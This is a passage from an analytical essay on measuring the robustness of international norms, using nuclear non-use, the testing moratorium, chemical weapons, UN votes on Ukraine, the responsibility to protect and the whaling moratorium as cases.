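The archives show that a norm emerged and influenced how officials argued, but how often it changed a decision is much less certain. Korea is the strongest case that it did, because some commanders in the field wanted to use the bomb and thought there were targets for it.

### Which norm, and which fear?

"Deterrence" and "the taboo" each cover more than one idea. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) separate five reasons why leaders might not use nuclear weapons, and test them against the current move to smaller and more accurate bombs. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin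 cite an estimate by Lieber and Press that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older weapon and perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones.

| Why leaders hold back | Likely effect of small, precise weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost: retaliation would do unbearable damage | Use becomes more likely, because a limited strike might provoke limited retaliation or none |
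| Credibility: they believe the enemy would carry out its threats | Use becomes less likely, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe |
| Taboo: any nuclear use is wrong, or others would treat it as wrong | Little change |
| Civilian immunity: nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes more likely |
| Contestation: people argue over which norms apply | Depends on who wins the argument |

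The rows on the nuclear taboo and on civilian immunity matter most for measurement. Both describe norms that have required the same conduct for eighty years, since almost any likely nuclear attack would have killed many civilians. Past restraint therefore cannot show which norm leaders were following. The two norms would differ over a small nuclear strike on a warship in mid-ocean, which the taboo forbids but civilian immunity might allow.

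Goddard and Larkin criticize most recent research for treating norms as fixed constraints and ignoring the arguments over them. In their example, campaigners for a nuclear ban describe the weapons as inhumane because they kill indiscriminately. An advocate of precise weapons can accept this and present a small, accurate bomb as the humane alternative. If that argument won, the campaign would have helped replace the line between nuclear and conventional weapons with one between precise and imprecise weapons.

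Scholars also disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Harald Müller holds that a prohibition with exceptions is not a taboo. Carpenter and Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo to the taboo on killing, which most people set aside when their own lives are in danger. The disagreement affects any robustness score, because if a taboo has to be absolute, one general willing to consider a nuclear strike for national survival is enough to disprove it.

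### The survey experiments

Leaders rarely have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so some researchers have asked the public instead. In a survey experiment, each participant reads a randomly chosen version of a story and answers the same questions as everyone else. Any difference between the groups' answers, beyond chance, comes from the detail the researchers changed.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a representative sample of American adults, recruited by the polling firm YouGov, a fictional news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional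 strike had only a 45 percent chance, about 51 percent did. Participants were more willing to approve of a nuclear strike that had already happened than to choose one. Roughly half approved when the weapons were equally effective, and about three quarters did when the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance.

Four in five people chose the conventional weapon when it worked as well as the nuclear one, so there was some aversion to nuclear use. But that aversion weakened quickly when avoiding nuclear weapons meant accepting a less effective strike. Most of those who opposed a nuclear strike were worried about its consequences. They feared it would set a precedent that might lead others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public's aversion was weak and had few of the features of a taboo.

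The story gave participants an easy choice, since the target was a terrorist bomb factory and the death toll was modest for a nuclear attack. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) made the choice resemble the one the United States faced in 1945. In its story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but its advance stalls. The United States can march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. YouGov again supplied a representative American sample.

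| Attack on Mashhad | Civilian deaths | Preferred it to the march on Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | about 56 percent |
| Nuclear | 2 million | about 48 percent |
| Conventional | 100,000 | about 67 percent |

For the same death toll, support was about 11 points lower if the weapon was nuclear. That gap measures the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. Raising the death toll twentyfold reduced support by only 8 points. Both norms had some effect, but neither came close to deciding the answer for most people. About six in ten said they would approve of the nuclear attack if the president ordered it, whichever death toll they had read.

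The result has held up in similar tests. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) repeated the Syrian experiment because the original analysis had dropped participants who failed a comprehension check, which can bias the results. With everyone included, they judged that the effect was probably stronger than first reported. According to Goddard and Larkin, later work by Dill, Sagan and Valentino found the same general pattern in Britain, France and Israel, where people preferred conventional weapons if all else was equal, accepted nuclear ones that worked better, and became less willing as more civilians died.

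Other researchers got different answers by changing what participants knew or thought about. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reran Sagan and Valentino's experiment with added questions about ethics and the laws of war, and found that norms against attacking civilians constrained opinion significantly. Several other teams found less support when the scenario mentioned the drawbacks of nuclear use. When Smetana and Onderco (2023) asked Russians about a demonstration explosion over an uninhabited area, respondents did not support even that. An explosion with no victims would not violate civilian immunity, so this is some of the better survey evidence for an aversion to the weapon itself.

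The original finding survives these replies, which show that answers shift in both directions with the wording of the question. An attitude that shifts so easily is not the automatic revulsion that "taboo" implies. The replies also give a reason for hope, because in a real crisis somebody would presumably bring up the law and the fallout.

### From the public to the leaders

The norm is meant to restrain the few people who can order a nuclear strike, and none of them was in the sample. A survey of the public is nearly irrelevant if leaders hold back because they personally find nuclear use abhorrent, but it is relevant if they hold back because they fear an outcry. In that case, the results suggest that an American president with a plausible military case would have less to fear at home than taboo theorists assumed.

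That argument still has two gaps. First, leaders act on what they expect the public to think, and a mistaken expectation restrains them as much as a correct one. Second, surveys of Americans cannot measure foreign reactions, and the outcry that worried Truman's advisers was largely foreign. The advisers thought about British objections, and about Asian governments that already suspected Washington of being willing to use on Asians a weapon it would not use on Europeans.

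Fewer studies examine people closer to the decision. Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and officers played out crises, and found that the players worried about both retaliation and a reputation for immoral warfare. Goddard and Larkin think such games are the most promising approach for future research, partly because players have to justify their choices to one another. They doubt that further public surveys are worth the ethical risk, since describing nuclear weapons as precise in a questionnaire may lead participants to believe that using them is acceptable.

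The survey experiments are the best evidence of how the American public would react to a nuclear strike, but a declassified memorandum from 1950 is still better evidence than a survey from 2015 for judging whether a president would order one.

### Nuclear tests: a norm with a treaty that is not in force

Governments have conducted 2,056 nuclear test explosions, according to *Nuclear norms under pressure* (Vieluf 2025), but they have almost stopped testing. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026) dates the last known tests to 1990 for Russia (then the Soviet Union), 1992 for the United States, 1996 for France and China, and 1998 for India and Pakistan. North Korea is the only country confirmed to have tested since, most recently in 2017.

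The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support is otherwise close to universal, with 188 signatures according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) and 179 ratifications according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). If scored on legal force alone, this norm would rank near the bottom, below the norms in many treaties that governments break every year.

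As with other norms, compliance with the norm against nuclear testing is weak evidence of the norm's strength when a state has little to gain from breaking it. The United States has tested more than a thousand times and can now simulate explosions on computers, and its officials have certified every year since 1996 that they have no technical need to test. Rusten argues that China, which has conducted far fewer tests, would gain more from a return to testing than either the United States or Russia. China's restraint is therefore the most informative part of the record, provided that China has in fact refrained from testing.

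In February 2026 the American Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and of muffling its tests underground to hide them from seismic stations. American officials estimated that the explosion was equivalent to about ten tons of TNT. China called the charge a lie and a pretext for American testing. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), its ambassador in Vienna cited the test-ban treaty organisation's statement that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The organisation then added that it had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart that day. Its network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and the tremors were far below that level, so it could not determine their cause.

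The dispute shows that any count of compliance is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. The record since 1998 is solid for large explosions, but nobody outside a state can tell whether it has refrained from very small ones or hidden them. The United States has suspected Russia as well as China of conducting such tests. Inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice only once the treaty is in force.

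The open challenge to the norm began in late October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days the energy secretary said that these would not involve nuclear explosions, but Trump told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing and "we're gonna test also", as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* reported. Vladimir Putin told his military to prepare options for a return to testing, while his spokesman said that Russia would keep to the moratorium unless the United States broke it. That autumn the United States voted for the first time against the United Nations' annual resolution supporting the treaty, which passed by 168 votes to one, with three abstentions. Russia and China both voted in favour, though Russia had withdrawn its ratification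 of the treaty two years earlier.

By late 2026 the restraint still appeared to be holding. In October the Arms Control Association noted that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. On 30 September the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada with the stated aim of improving detection of other countries' small nuclear tests. In November some 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026) reported that the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said the same month that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia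 would respond.

The thirteen months without a US nuclear test after Trump's order are stronger evidence of a norm against testing than an equally long period in the early 2000s, because this time a president had said that he wanted to test. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the United States may only be getting ready. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) describes an internal NNSA plan to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028. The US weapons laboratories also still see no need for a test, which would explain the delay without any norm.

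Acceptance has clearly weakened where it matters most, since Washington and Moscow now both describe their restraint as conditional on the other's. If governments hold back only while their rivals do, they are following their interests at least as much as an obligation, and one confirmed test could end the moratorium quickly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, warned in August of a chain of reciprocal tests (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

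Better monitoring could at least settle the factual dispute. In 2023 the head of the NNSA proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their test sites. A nuclear chain reaction releases neutrons, so the detectors would show whether an experiment had produced one, however small. By October 2026 the United States was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). In December, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) announced talks among all three countries.

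## Excuses, denials and the reactions of other states

When a government breaks a norm, other states ask why. Its answer and their response are evidence of how robust the norm is. Even years of compliance don't produce this evidence, because a government that complies rarely has to explain itself.

### Word and deed

A government can affirm a norm or reject it, and it can comply or violate, which gives four combinations.

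| | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirms** | Fits a robust norm, but also a norm that asks for little | Acceptance survives, at least in public, but the norm has failed to guide conduct |
| **Rejects** | Interest or fear probably explains the restraint, which may end when they change | The norm has no hold on this government, and its future depends on everyone else |

India has never signed the nuclear test ban and calls its own moratorium voluntary, which leaves it free to resume testing. Syria affirmed the norm against chemical weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but it went on using them. North Korea announces its nuclear tests with pride, but its open defiance has done limited damage to the norm against testing because hardly any other government has defended the tests.

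The table is most useful for following a government over time. Suppose a government has tortured prisoners for years while denying it, and then begins to defend torture as legitimate. A count of violations might show no change, but the government has stopped accepting the norm even in public.

### What a violator's answer concedes

Violators can respond to an accusation in many ways. The table orders these responses by how much of the norm they leave intact, using the example of a government that has gassed a town.

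| Response | What the government does or says | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Keeps inspectors out and says nothing | Exposure would be costly |
| Denial of the facts | "The rebels did it" | Whoever did it did wrong |
| Excuse | "A local commander disobeyed orders" | The act was wrong, and our forces did it |
| Claimed exception | "The enemy used gas first, and the law lets us reply" | The ban binds us in all other cases |
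| Redefinition | "It was only tear gas, which the ban doesn't cover" | There is a ban, but a narrower one |
| Open rejection | "Gas is a weapon like any other" | Nothing |

Governments that give the earlier responses concede the norm, because those responses would make no sense without it. The United States did this when it explained its use of land mines in South Korea. Redefinition is more dangerous, because a government that wins the argument can repeat the act without regarding it as a violation. American officials tried this when they denied that waterboarding was torture.

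A government that lies about a gas attack expects others to care about the rule against gas, but may not care about it itself. Secrecy is the weakest evidence, because governments hide many things for ordinary military reasons. Italy concealed the nationality of its submarines in 1937 partly to avoid a fight with the British navy, and would have had that motive even if no rule had protected merchant ships.

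Governments also change their answers as the pressure on them changes. Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, uses the term rhetorical adaptation for a state's use of a norm's content to resist demands for compliance or to make its violation look smaller. She distinguishes norm disregard, avoidance, interpretation and signalling, and traces a sequence of them through six decades of Turkey's official account of the Armenian genocide. Turkish diplomats have argued that the legal definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and that the Ottoman government had no such intent. In 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, offered condolences to the descendants of the Armenians who died, without accepting the word genocide. Turkey's arguments show that the norm against genocide became harder to ignore, but an observer who scored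 only their tone would record steady progress and miss that Turkey used them to resist the charge.

### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and attacked Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether such conduct was forbidden by customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as obligatory. A sceptic might have doubted that it was, because states had so often used force and interfered in one another's affairs.

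The Court replied that states need not follow a rule perfectly for it to exist. Their conduct must be generally consistent with it, and they must treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. If a state that seems to break a rule defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence is a bad one.

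The American defence was weak. The United States claimed to be protecting El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica from an armed attack by Nicaragua. But El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of such an attack, or ask for American help on that basis, until August 1984, years after the American operations had begun. The Court rejected the claim of self-defence but still counted it as support for the ban on force.

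The judges also said that a rule may change if a state relies on a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states share its view in principle. American officials had given other reasons for intervening, such as Nicaragua's ideology and the size of its arsenal. The Court treated these as statements of policy, because the United States had never argued that the law allowed intervention on those grounds.

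That is reasonable for a court deciding whether a rule exists, but too generous as a measure of robustness. The political reasons probably explain Washington's actions better than its legal defence does, and they suggest that the rule had little influence on the decision. The Court itself looked beyond the parties' statements. Both parties agreed that force was unlawful, but the Court still checked that state practice confirmed it.

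### When talk is cheap, and when it traps the speaker

Any state can claim self-defence, even falsely. On 31 August 1939 the SS staged a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and the next day Hitler told the Reichstag that German troops were returning fire. By the Court's reasoning, this claim of self-defence confirmed the rule against aggression, even though the rule did not stop Germany from invading Poland.

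The usual reply is that a state's public position can constrain it later. Stimmer argues that once other states widely accept an interpretation of a norm, they expect the state that proposed it to stick to it, and that this can "entrap" even powerful states that would now prefer to act differently. A government that contradicts itself loses credibility, and others become less willing to cooperate with it.

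In the Nicaragua case, for example, the Court cited an earlier American argument against the United States. The United Nations Charter requires a state acting in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately. American diplomats had told the Council that a state's failure to report contradicted its claim to be acting in collective self-defence, but the United States later failed to report its own operations.

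But the United States' earlier position counted against it only in court. It had already refused to take part in that stage of the case, and in October 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. A government's earlier position restrains it only if someone it depends on is prepared to hold it to that position. Vague promises don't restrain a government, because they contain nothing definite to contradict. And a government that disputes the facts can keep affirming the norm without contradicting itself.

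Some governments contest a norm through their actions without offering an argument. Stimmer and Wisken (2019) call this behavioural contestation, in which a government's actions imply that it understands a norm differently from others, or ranks it lower, whatever it says. Chatham House's *New special section on ‘The dynamics of dissent’ published in International Affairs* (2019) gives two examples from the SARS epidemic. China withheld information about the outbreak, and the World Health Organization advised travellers to avoid affected places, although its members had never clearly given it that power.

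Inaction is hard to score, because a government that does nothing may disagree with a norm or may be unable to carry it out. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, add that officials may believe everyone shares their reading of a norm until they have to apply it. One useful test is whether a government acts once the obstacle is removed. For example, if it still sends out no labour inspectors after foreign donors have paid for them, poverty no longer explains the inaction.

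### Third-party reaction as a measure

Other governments' responses to a violation show whether the norm has support beyond the victim. An observer using these responses as a measure has to record which governments objected and what they sacrificed to do so, because issuing a statement takes much less sacrifice than giving up trade or sending forces.

A state's condemnation of a rival is weak evidence that it supports the norm at issue. The Soviet Union would have voted against the United States over Nicaragua whatever it thought of the rule. Britain and France abstained on the resolution that the United States vetoed. Abstaining was a mild response, but it is stronger evidence because both were American allies with no motive to embarrass the United States.

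Condemnation alone can make a norm seem stronger than it is. In March 1984, during the Iran–Iraq War, United Nations experts confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agent had been used against Iranian troops. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq as responsible until March 1986. Several of its permanent members were helping Iraq and did not want Iran to win.

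Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. In disputes about what a norm means, Stimmer reads silence as indecision while several interpretations are still competing, but as approval once one is about to prevail, because a state that disagrees then has a strong reason to object before a precedent forms. Applied to violations, this implies that silence does more harm when the violator claims a new right, which silence may help to create, than when it lies about the facts, since other states can ignore a lie without endorsing anything. Governments may also stay silent because they fear the violator or depend on it, so an observer should look at what they do when they are not under that pressure.

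### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, with sarin, killing at least 734 people. President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line" the year before, and Orchard and Wiener describe him as bound by that declaration. He announced that he would strike, but the British parliament voted against joining him and Congress seemed unlikely to agree. The crisis ended when Russia and the United States arranged for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and the Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2118.

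Syria denied the attack, and Russia blamed the rebels. Neither argued that a government may use gas when its survival is at stake. Richard Price, a leading historian of the norm, concluded that the debate showed the norm was robust, because the violator did not reject it and nobody claimed an exception.

Price was right about acceptance, but the attacks continued. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta. One killed at least 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the United States bombed a Syrian air base in response. Another killed at least 40 at Douma a year later, and Britain and France joined the United States in a larger strike. Orchard and Wiener report that the attacks did not decline after the first strike but paused after the second, until the United States alleged a new one in 2019.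 Deterrence may explain the pause, but by then the government had also recaptured most of the places it had been attacking with gas.

The strikes took more effort and risk than condemnation usually does, and they arguably violated a different norm, since the Security Council had not authorised them. Russia called the 2017 strike an act of aggression. Bolivia condemned both the strike and chemical attacks, which makes its objection to chemical weapons more credible than that of a government that only sided with its friends. In 2018 Russia asked the Council to condemn the second round of strikes and won only three of the fifteen votes, its own and those of China and Bolivia.

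Stimmer suggests that a dispute over facts may harm a norm less than other disputes, because the parties can still agree on the rule and on what should follow. That depends on whether anyone can establish the facts. In 2017 a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, found Syria responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. Denying the facts left the stated rule unchallenged, but ending the investigation removed a means of enforcing it. The convention's members worked around the veto by giving the OPCW itself the power to identify those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

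The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* treats Syria as part of a decline in the norm. It stresses how unevenly governments have punished violators, and also cites two assassination plots with nerve agents: the killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother in Malaysia in 2017 and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, for which Russia denied responsibility. These cases are good evidence that the norm restrains some governments less than it did, but they do little to show that governments have stopped accepting it, because even the suspected governments denied responsibility.

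In Ukraine the agents are mostly weaker and the evidence is less complete. The US State Department determined in May 2024 that Russia had used riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected at the front contained CS, a type of tear gas. The OPCW had no mandate to say who had used it. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russia of widespread and growing use of such agents, including chloropicrin. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

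The dispute is again about facts, and the reaction has been much weaker than it was over Ghouta, consisting mainly of statements and sanctions on particular units and officials. When gas drives soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, a coroner would attribute few of the deaths to gas. If governments come to treat this use of gas as minor, the ban will have narrowed without anyone proposing to redefine it.

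### The General Assembly votes on Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke the norm against conquest, but Russia again avoided openly rejecting it. Russia denied beforehand that it would invade. When it invaded, it told the Security Council it was acting in self-defence under the UN Charter, and President Putin spoke of stopping a genocide. That September, Russia announced that four Ukrainian regions had chosen in referendums to join it. President Medvedev had made a similar argument in 2008 when he recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, citing the Charter and the right of peoples to decide their own future.

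A claimed exception to a norm may support the norm if other states reject the claim. The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote, has the longest record of their responses.

| Date | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Deplored Russia's aggression and demanded withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 24 March 2022 | Demanded protection for civilians and access for aid | 140 | 5 | 38 |
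| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Declared the annexations invalid | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Called for Russia to pay reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
| 23 February 2023 | Set out principles for peace and demanded withdrawal | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| 11 July 2024 | Demanded that Russia leave the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | 99 | 9 | 60 |
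| 24 February 2025 | Adopted Ukraine's text, which recalled the demand for withdrawal | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| 24 February 2025 | Adopted an American text on peace, after European amendments | 93 | 8 | 73 |
| 3 December 2025 | Demanded the return of Ukrainian children | 91 | 12 | 57 |
| 24 February 2026 | Called for a ceasefire and a lasting peace | 107 | 12 | 51 |

Much of the fall and partial recovery in the column of votes in favour comes from the wording of the resolutions. Support fell by 49 votes in the five weeks between October and November 2022, and hardly any government can have changed its mind about conquest in that time. The November resolution was more controversial because it concerned reparations. Some governments that reject annexation doubted that the Assembly should be arranging them, and others did not want to punish Russia.

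A fair comparison of votes requires resolutions that make similar demands. The resolutions of March 2022 and February 2023 both demanded that Russia withdraw immediately and completely, and both received 141 votes, so a year of war had not reduced support. The Ukrainian text of February 2025 repeated that demand in milder language and received 93 votes. Because the wording was milder, the loss of 48 votes reflects a real fall in support.

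The timing suggests that the change in American policy helped cause the fall in support. The Assembly's resolution each December on human rights in the occupied parts of Ukraine, which changes less from year to year, drew between 78 and 82 votes from 2022 to 2024. Support therefore seems to have been fairly steady until shortly before February 2025, when the new American administration voted with Russia against the Ukrainian text. The 99 votes on the nuclear plant in July 2024 fit this account less well, and may mean that some governments were already losing interest. But many of the governments that moved to abstention in 2025 did so while the United States was pressing for negotiations and promoting its own text, which did not call Russia the aggressor. They may have been avoiding a quarrel with the United States rather than becoming more tolerant of conquest.

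The rise to 107 votes in February 2026 is equally ambiguous. A call for a ceasefire is easier to support than a demand for withdrawal, and the United States abstained this time instead of voting against. Attendance also affects the count. The resolution on children received two fewer votes than Ukraine's text had in February 2025, but a larger share of the votes cast, because 33 members did not vote on it, compared with 17 on Ukraine's text.

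Support for joint statements is not directly comparable with votes, because a government has to volunteer to sign a statement, whereas everyone present at a vote faces a choice. In August 2026 the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that only 50 of the 193 members had backed a statement calling the invasion illegal, and that the United States was not among them. *51 из 193 государств* (Кондратьева, 2026) gave a figure of 51 for another statement in September. Both figures are far below the 107 votes in February, but the difference may not reflect a rapid loss of support. The French foreign minister compared two statements instead, and pointed out that the September one had 11 more signatories than the one a year earlier.

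Governments gave up little by casting any of these votes. Only about forty have imposed sanctions on Russia, and India, which abstained on the main resolutions, became one of the largest buyers of Russian oil. But almost all governments, including most of those that abstain, have not recognised the annexations. When Russia proposed in September 2026 that the Assembly drop the occupied territories from its agenda, no other member of the committee that sets the agenda voted for the proposal, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

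## Challenging a norm's validity and disputing its application

Russia defended its invasion of Ukraine as an exception to the norm against conquest. It could instead have argued that states are free to conquer their neighbours. A state that makes either argument contests the norm, meaning that it openly disputes it, but the second argument seems far more dangerous. Scholars of norms took some time to include this difference in their theories.

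### Does dispute weaken a norm or sustain it?

Much early research implied that any dispute weakens a norm. In Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, a norm is most secure once people have stopped debating it, so renewed debate suggests that it has become less secure. McKeown, a scholar of norm erosion, wrote that norms "will always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged". Deitelhoff and Zimmermann trace this view partly to academic politics, because the first norm researchers had to convince sceptical colleagues that norms influenced states at all, and disputed norms were poor examples.

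Antje Wiener took nearly the opposite view, arguing that a norm's meaning depends on who applies it, because politicians, officials and lawyers from different countries bring different training and assumptions to the same words. Arguing about a norm brings these differences into the open, and the norm gains legitimacy when people have had the chance to do so. Wiener added that this works only if people deal with one another over a long period in a shared setting, and that there can be too much contestation.

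Neither view helps much with measurement. The older view predicts that every disputed norm will decline, and many have not. Wiener's view allows for both outcomes but gives no threshold between them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's answer is that the effect depends on what people are arguing about. Their argument has four premises:

1. A norm rests mainly on its addressees' acceptance and only secondarily on enforcement.
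2. Nobody who drafts a norm can foresee every situation. People therefore have to work out whether it fits a new case and what it requires there, and they will often disagree.
3. People who disagree about this still take the norm for granted. When they reach an answer, the norm becomes more specific and its addressees know better what others expect. This is applicatory contestation, and it usually strengthens a norm.
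4. People can also dispute whether a norm's core claims are right or binding at all. This is validity contestation, and it attacks the acceptance on which the norm rests. If it spreads, violations become common and other actors stop calling them violations.

Disputes over a norm's application help the norm only if they end, at least for a while. If governments never stop arguing about what a norm requires, nobody can tell a violation from a permitted act, and criticism of violators loses its force. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann don't say how long a dispute can last before it weakens the norm.

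They expect more disputes over application when a norm is vague, and when it requires actors to act rather than refrain from acting. Counting disputes is therefore a bad way to measure robustness, because a vague duty to help others will attract more disputes than a precise ban that is no more robust.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A dispute over application can also leave a norm clearer but less restrictive, as the American redefinition of torture would have done if it had succeeded.

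*Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* questions the fourth premise. It argues that governments that reject a norm almost always explain why, and their explanations give the norm a definite meaning, so even challenging a norm's validity can help to stabilise it. This is a fair point about clarity, but a norm can remain clear after losing all its supporters.

### The responsibility to protect

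Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use the responsibility to protect, or R2P, as their example of a norm that has survived constant dispute. At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments agreed that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should help it do so. If a state fails massively, the international community should act through the Security Council.

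An international commission had proposed a stronger version in 2001, with criteria for the use of force. The commission also asked the Council's permanent members to hold back their vetoes and suggested that the General Assembly could authorise an intervention if the Council was deadlocked. The summit left these provisions out, and some scholars called the result "R2P lite".

Within months several governments had backed away from even this version, and in 2006 the Council endorsed it only after bitter negotiations. The Council cited R2P when it called on Sudan to admit peacekeepers to Darfur but dropped the reference from later Darfur resolutions, and it never applied the norm to Somalia. In 2011 it authorised force in Libya, recalling the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their people. When the Syrian government attacked its own population the same year, Russia and China vetoed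 the Council's attempts to respond.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that nearly all disputes over the responsibility to protect (R2P) were about its application, in reply to critics who concluded that it was a slogan. Governments disagreed over whether a particular crisis qualified, whether outsiders had a duty to intervene or only permission, and whether they could overthrow a government. Hardly any government denied that states owe their people protection. In 2009, the great majority of the UN General Assembly declined to renegotiate the norm.

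One dispute seems to have made R2P clearer. After Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008 and the junta refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called on the Security Council to invoke R2P and deliver aid without the junta's consent. Other governments refused. The debate established that R2P does not generally cover natural disasters, unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people.

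This is good evidence that governments accept R2P, but much weaker evidence that it guides what they do. A government can easily agree that somebody should stop massacres if it can treat every actual massacre as an exception. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's own condition, an endless dispute over application should count against a norm, and the dispute over when R2P calls for intervention had already lasted eight years when they wrote.

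### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling is their example of a dispute that shifted from a norm's application to its validity. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War to conserve whales for the whaling industry, but it allowed catches so large that stocks collapsed. In the 1970s environmental and animal welfare groups began a worldwide campaign against whaling, and the United States, a former whaling country, joined them. The campaigners needed three quarters of the votes, so they encouraged developing countries that did not hunt whales to join the commission. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium, with exemptions for scientific research and for indigenous communities that depend on whales.

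American pressure also helped. The United States could ban seafood imports from countries that undermined fishing agreements, and it threatened Japan and the Soviet Union with such a ban. Norway had lodged a formal objection, which exempted it from the moratorium, but it stopped too, and by the end of the 1980s there was no commercial whaling anywhere.

Many of the disputes that followed were about the exemptions. The Makah, a Native American people in Washington State, wanted a quota even though they had not hunted whales for 70 years. They had stopped because industrial whalers had wiped out the local stocks. Japan went on killing whales in the Antarctic under the exemption for research. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the Japanese programme did not qualify. In these disputes, neither the Makah nor Japan argued that the moratorium itself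 was wrong.

During the 1990s, some governments began to challenge the validity of the moratorium on commercial whaling. Opponents of whaling had originally defended the moratorium as a temporary measure because nobody knew how many whales were left. When it became clear that some populations, such as minke whales, were not endangered, the same governments blocked or delayed proposals to reopen the hunt. Norway and Iceland replied that people may use any natural resource sustainably. Several Caribbean and African states, some with no interest in whaling themselves, complained that Western environmentalists were deciding what the rest of the world could eat. In 2006 the whaling states and their allies won a vote in the International Whaling Commission for the first time since 1982, although they were far from the three-quarters majority needed to lift the moratorium.

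Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude that the norm's validity had weakened, but they found no surge in whaling. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, and together they killed 516 minke whales in 2012. Much of the evidence for the weakening was therefore the validity contestation itself, so the circularity problem arises again.

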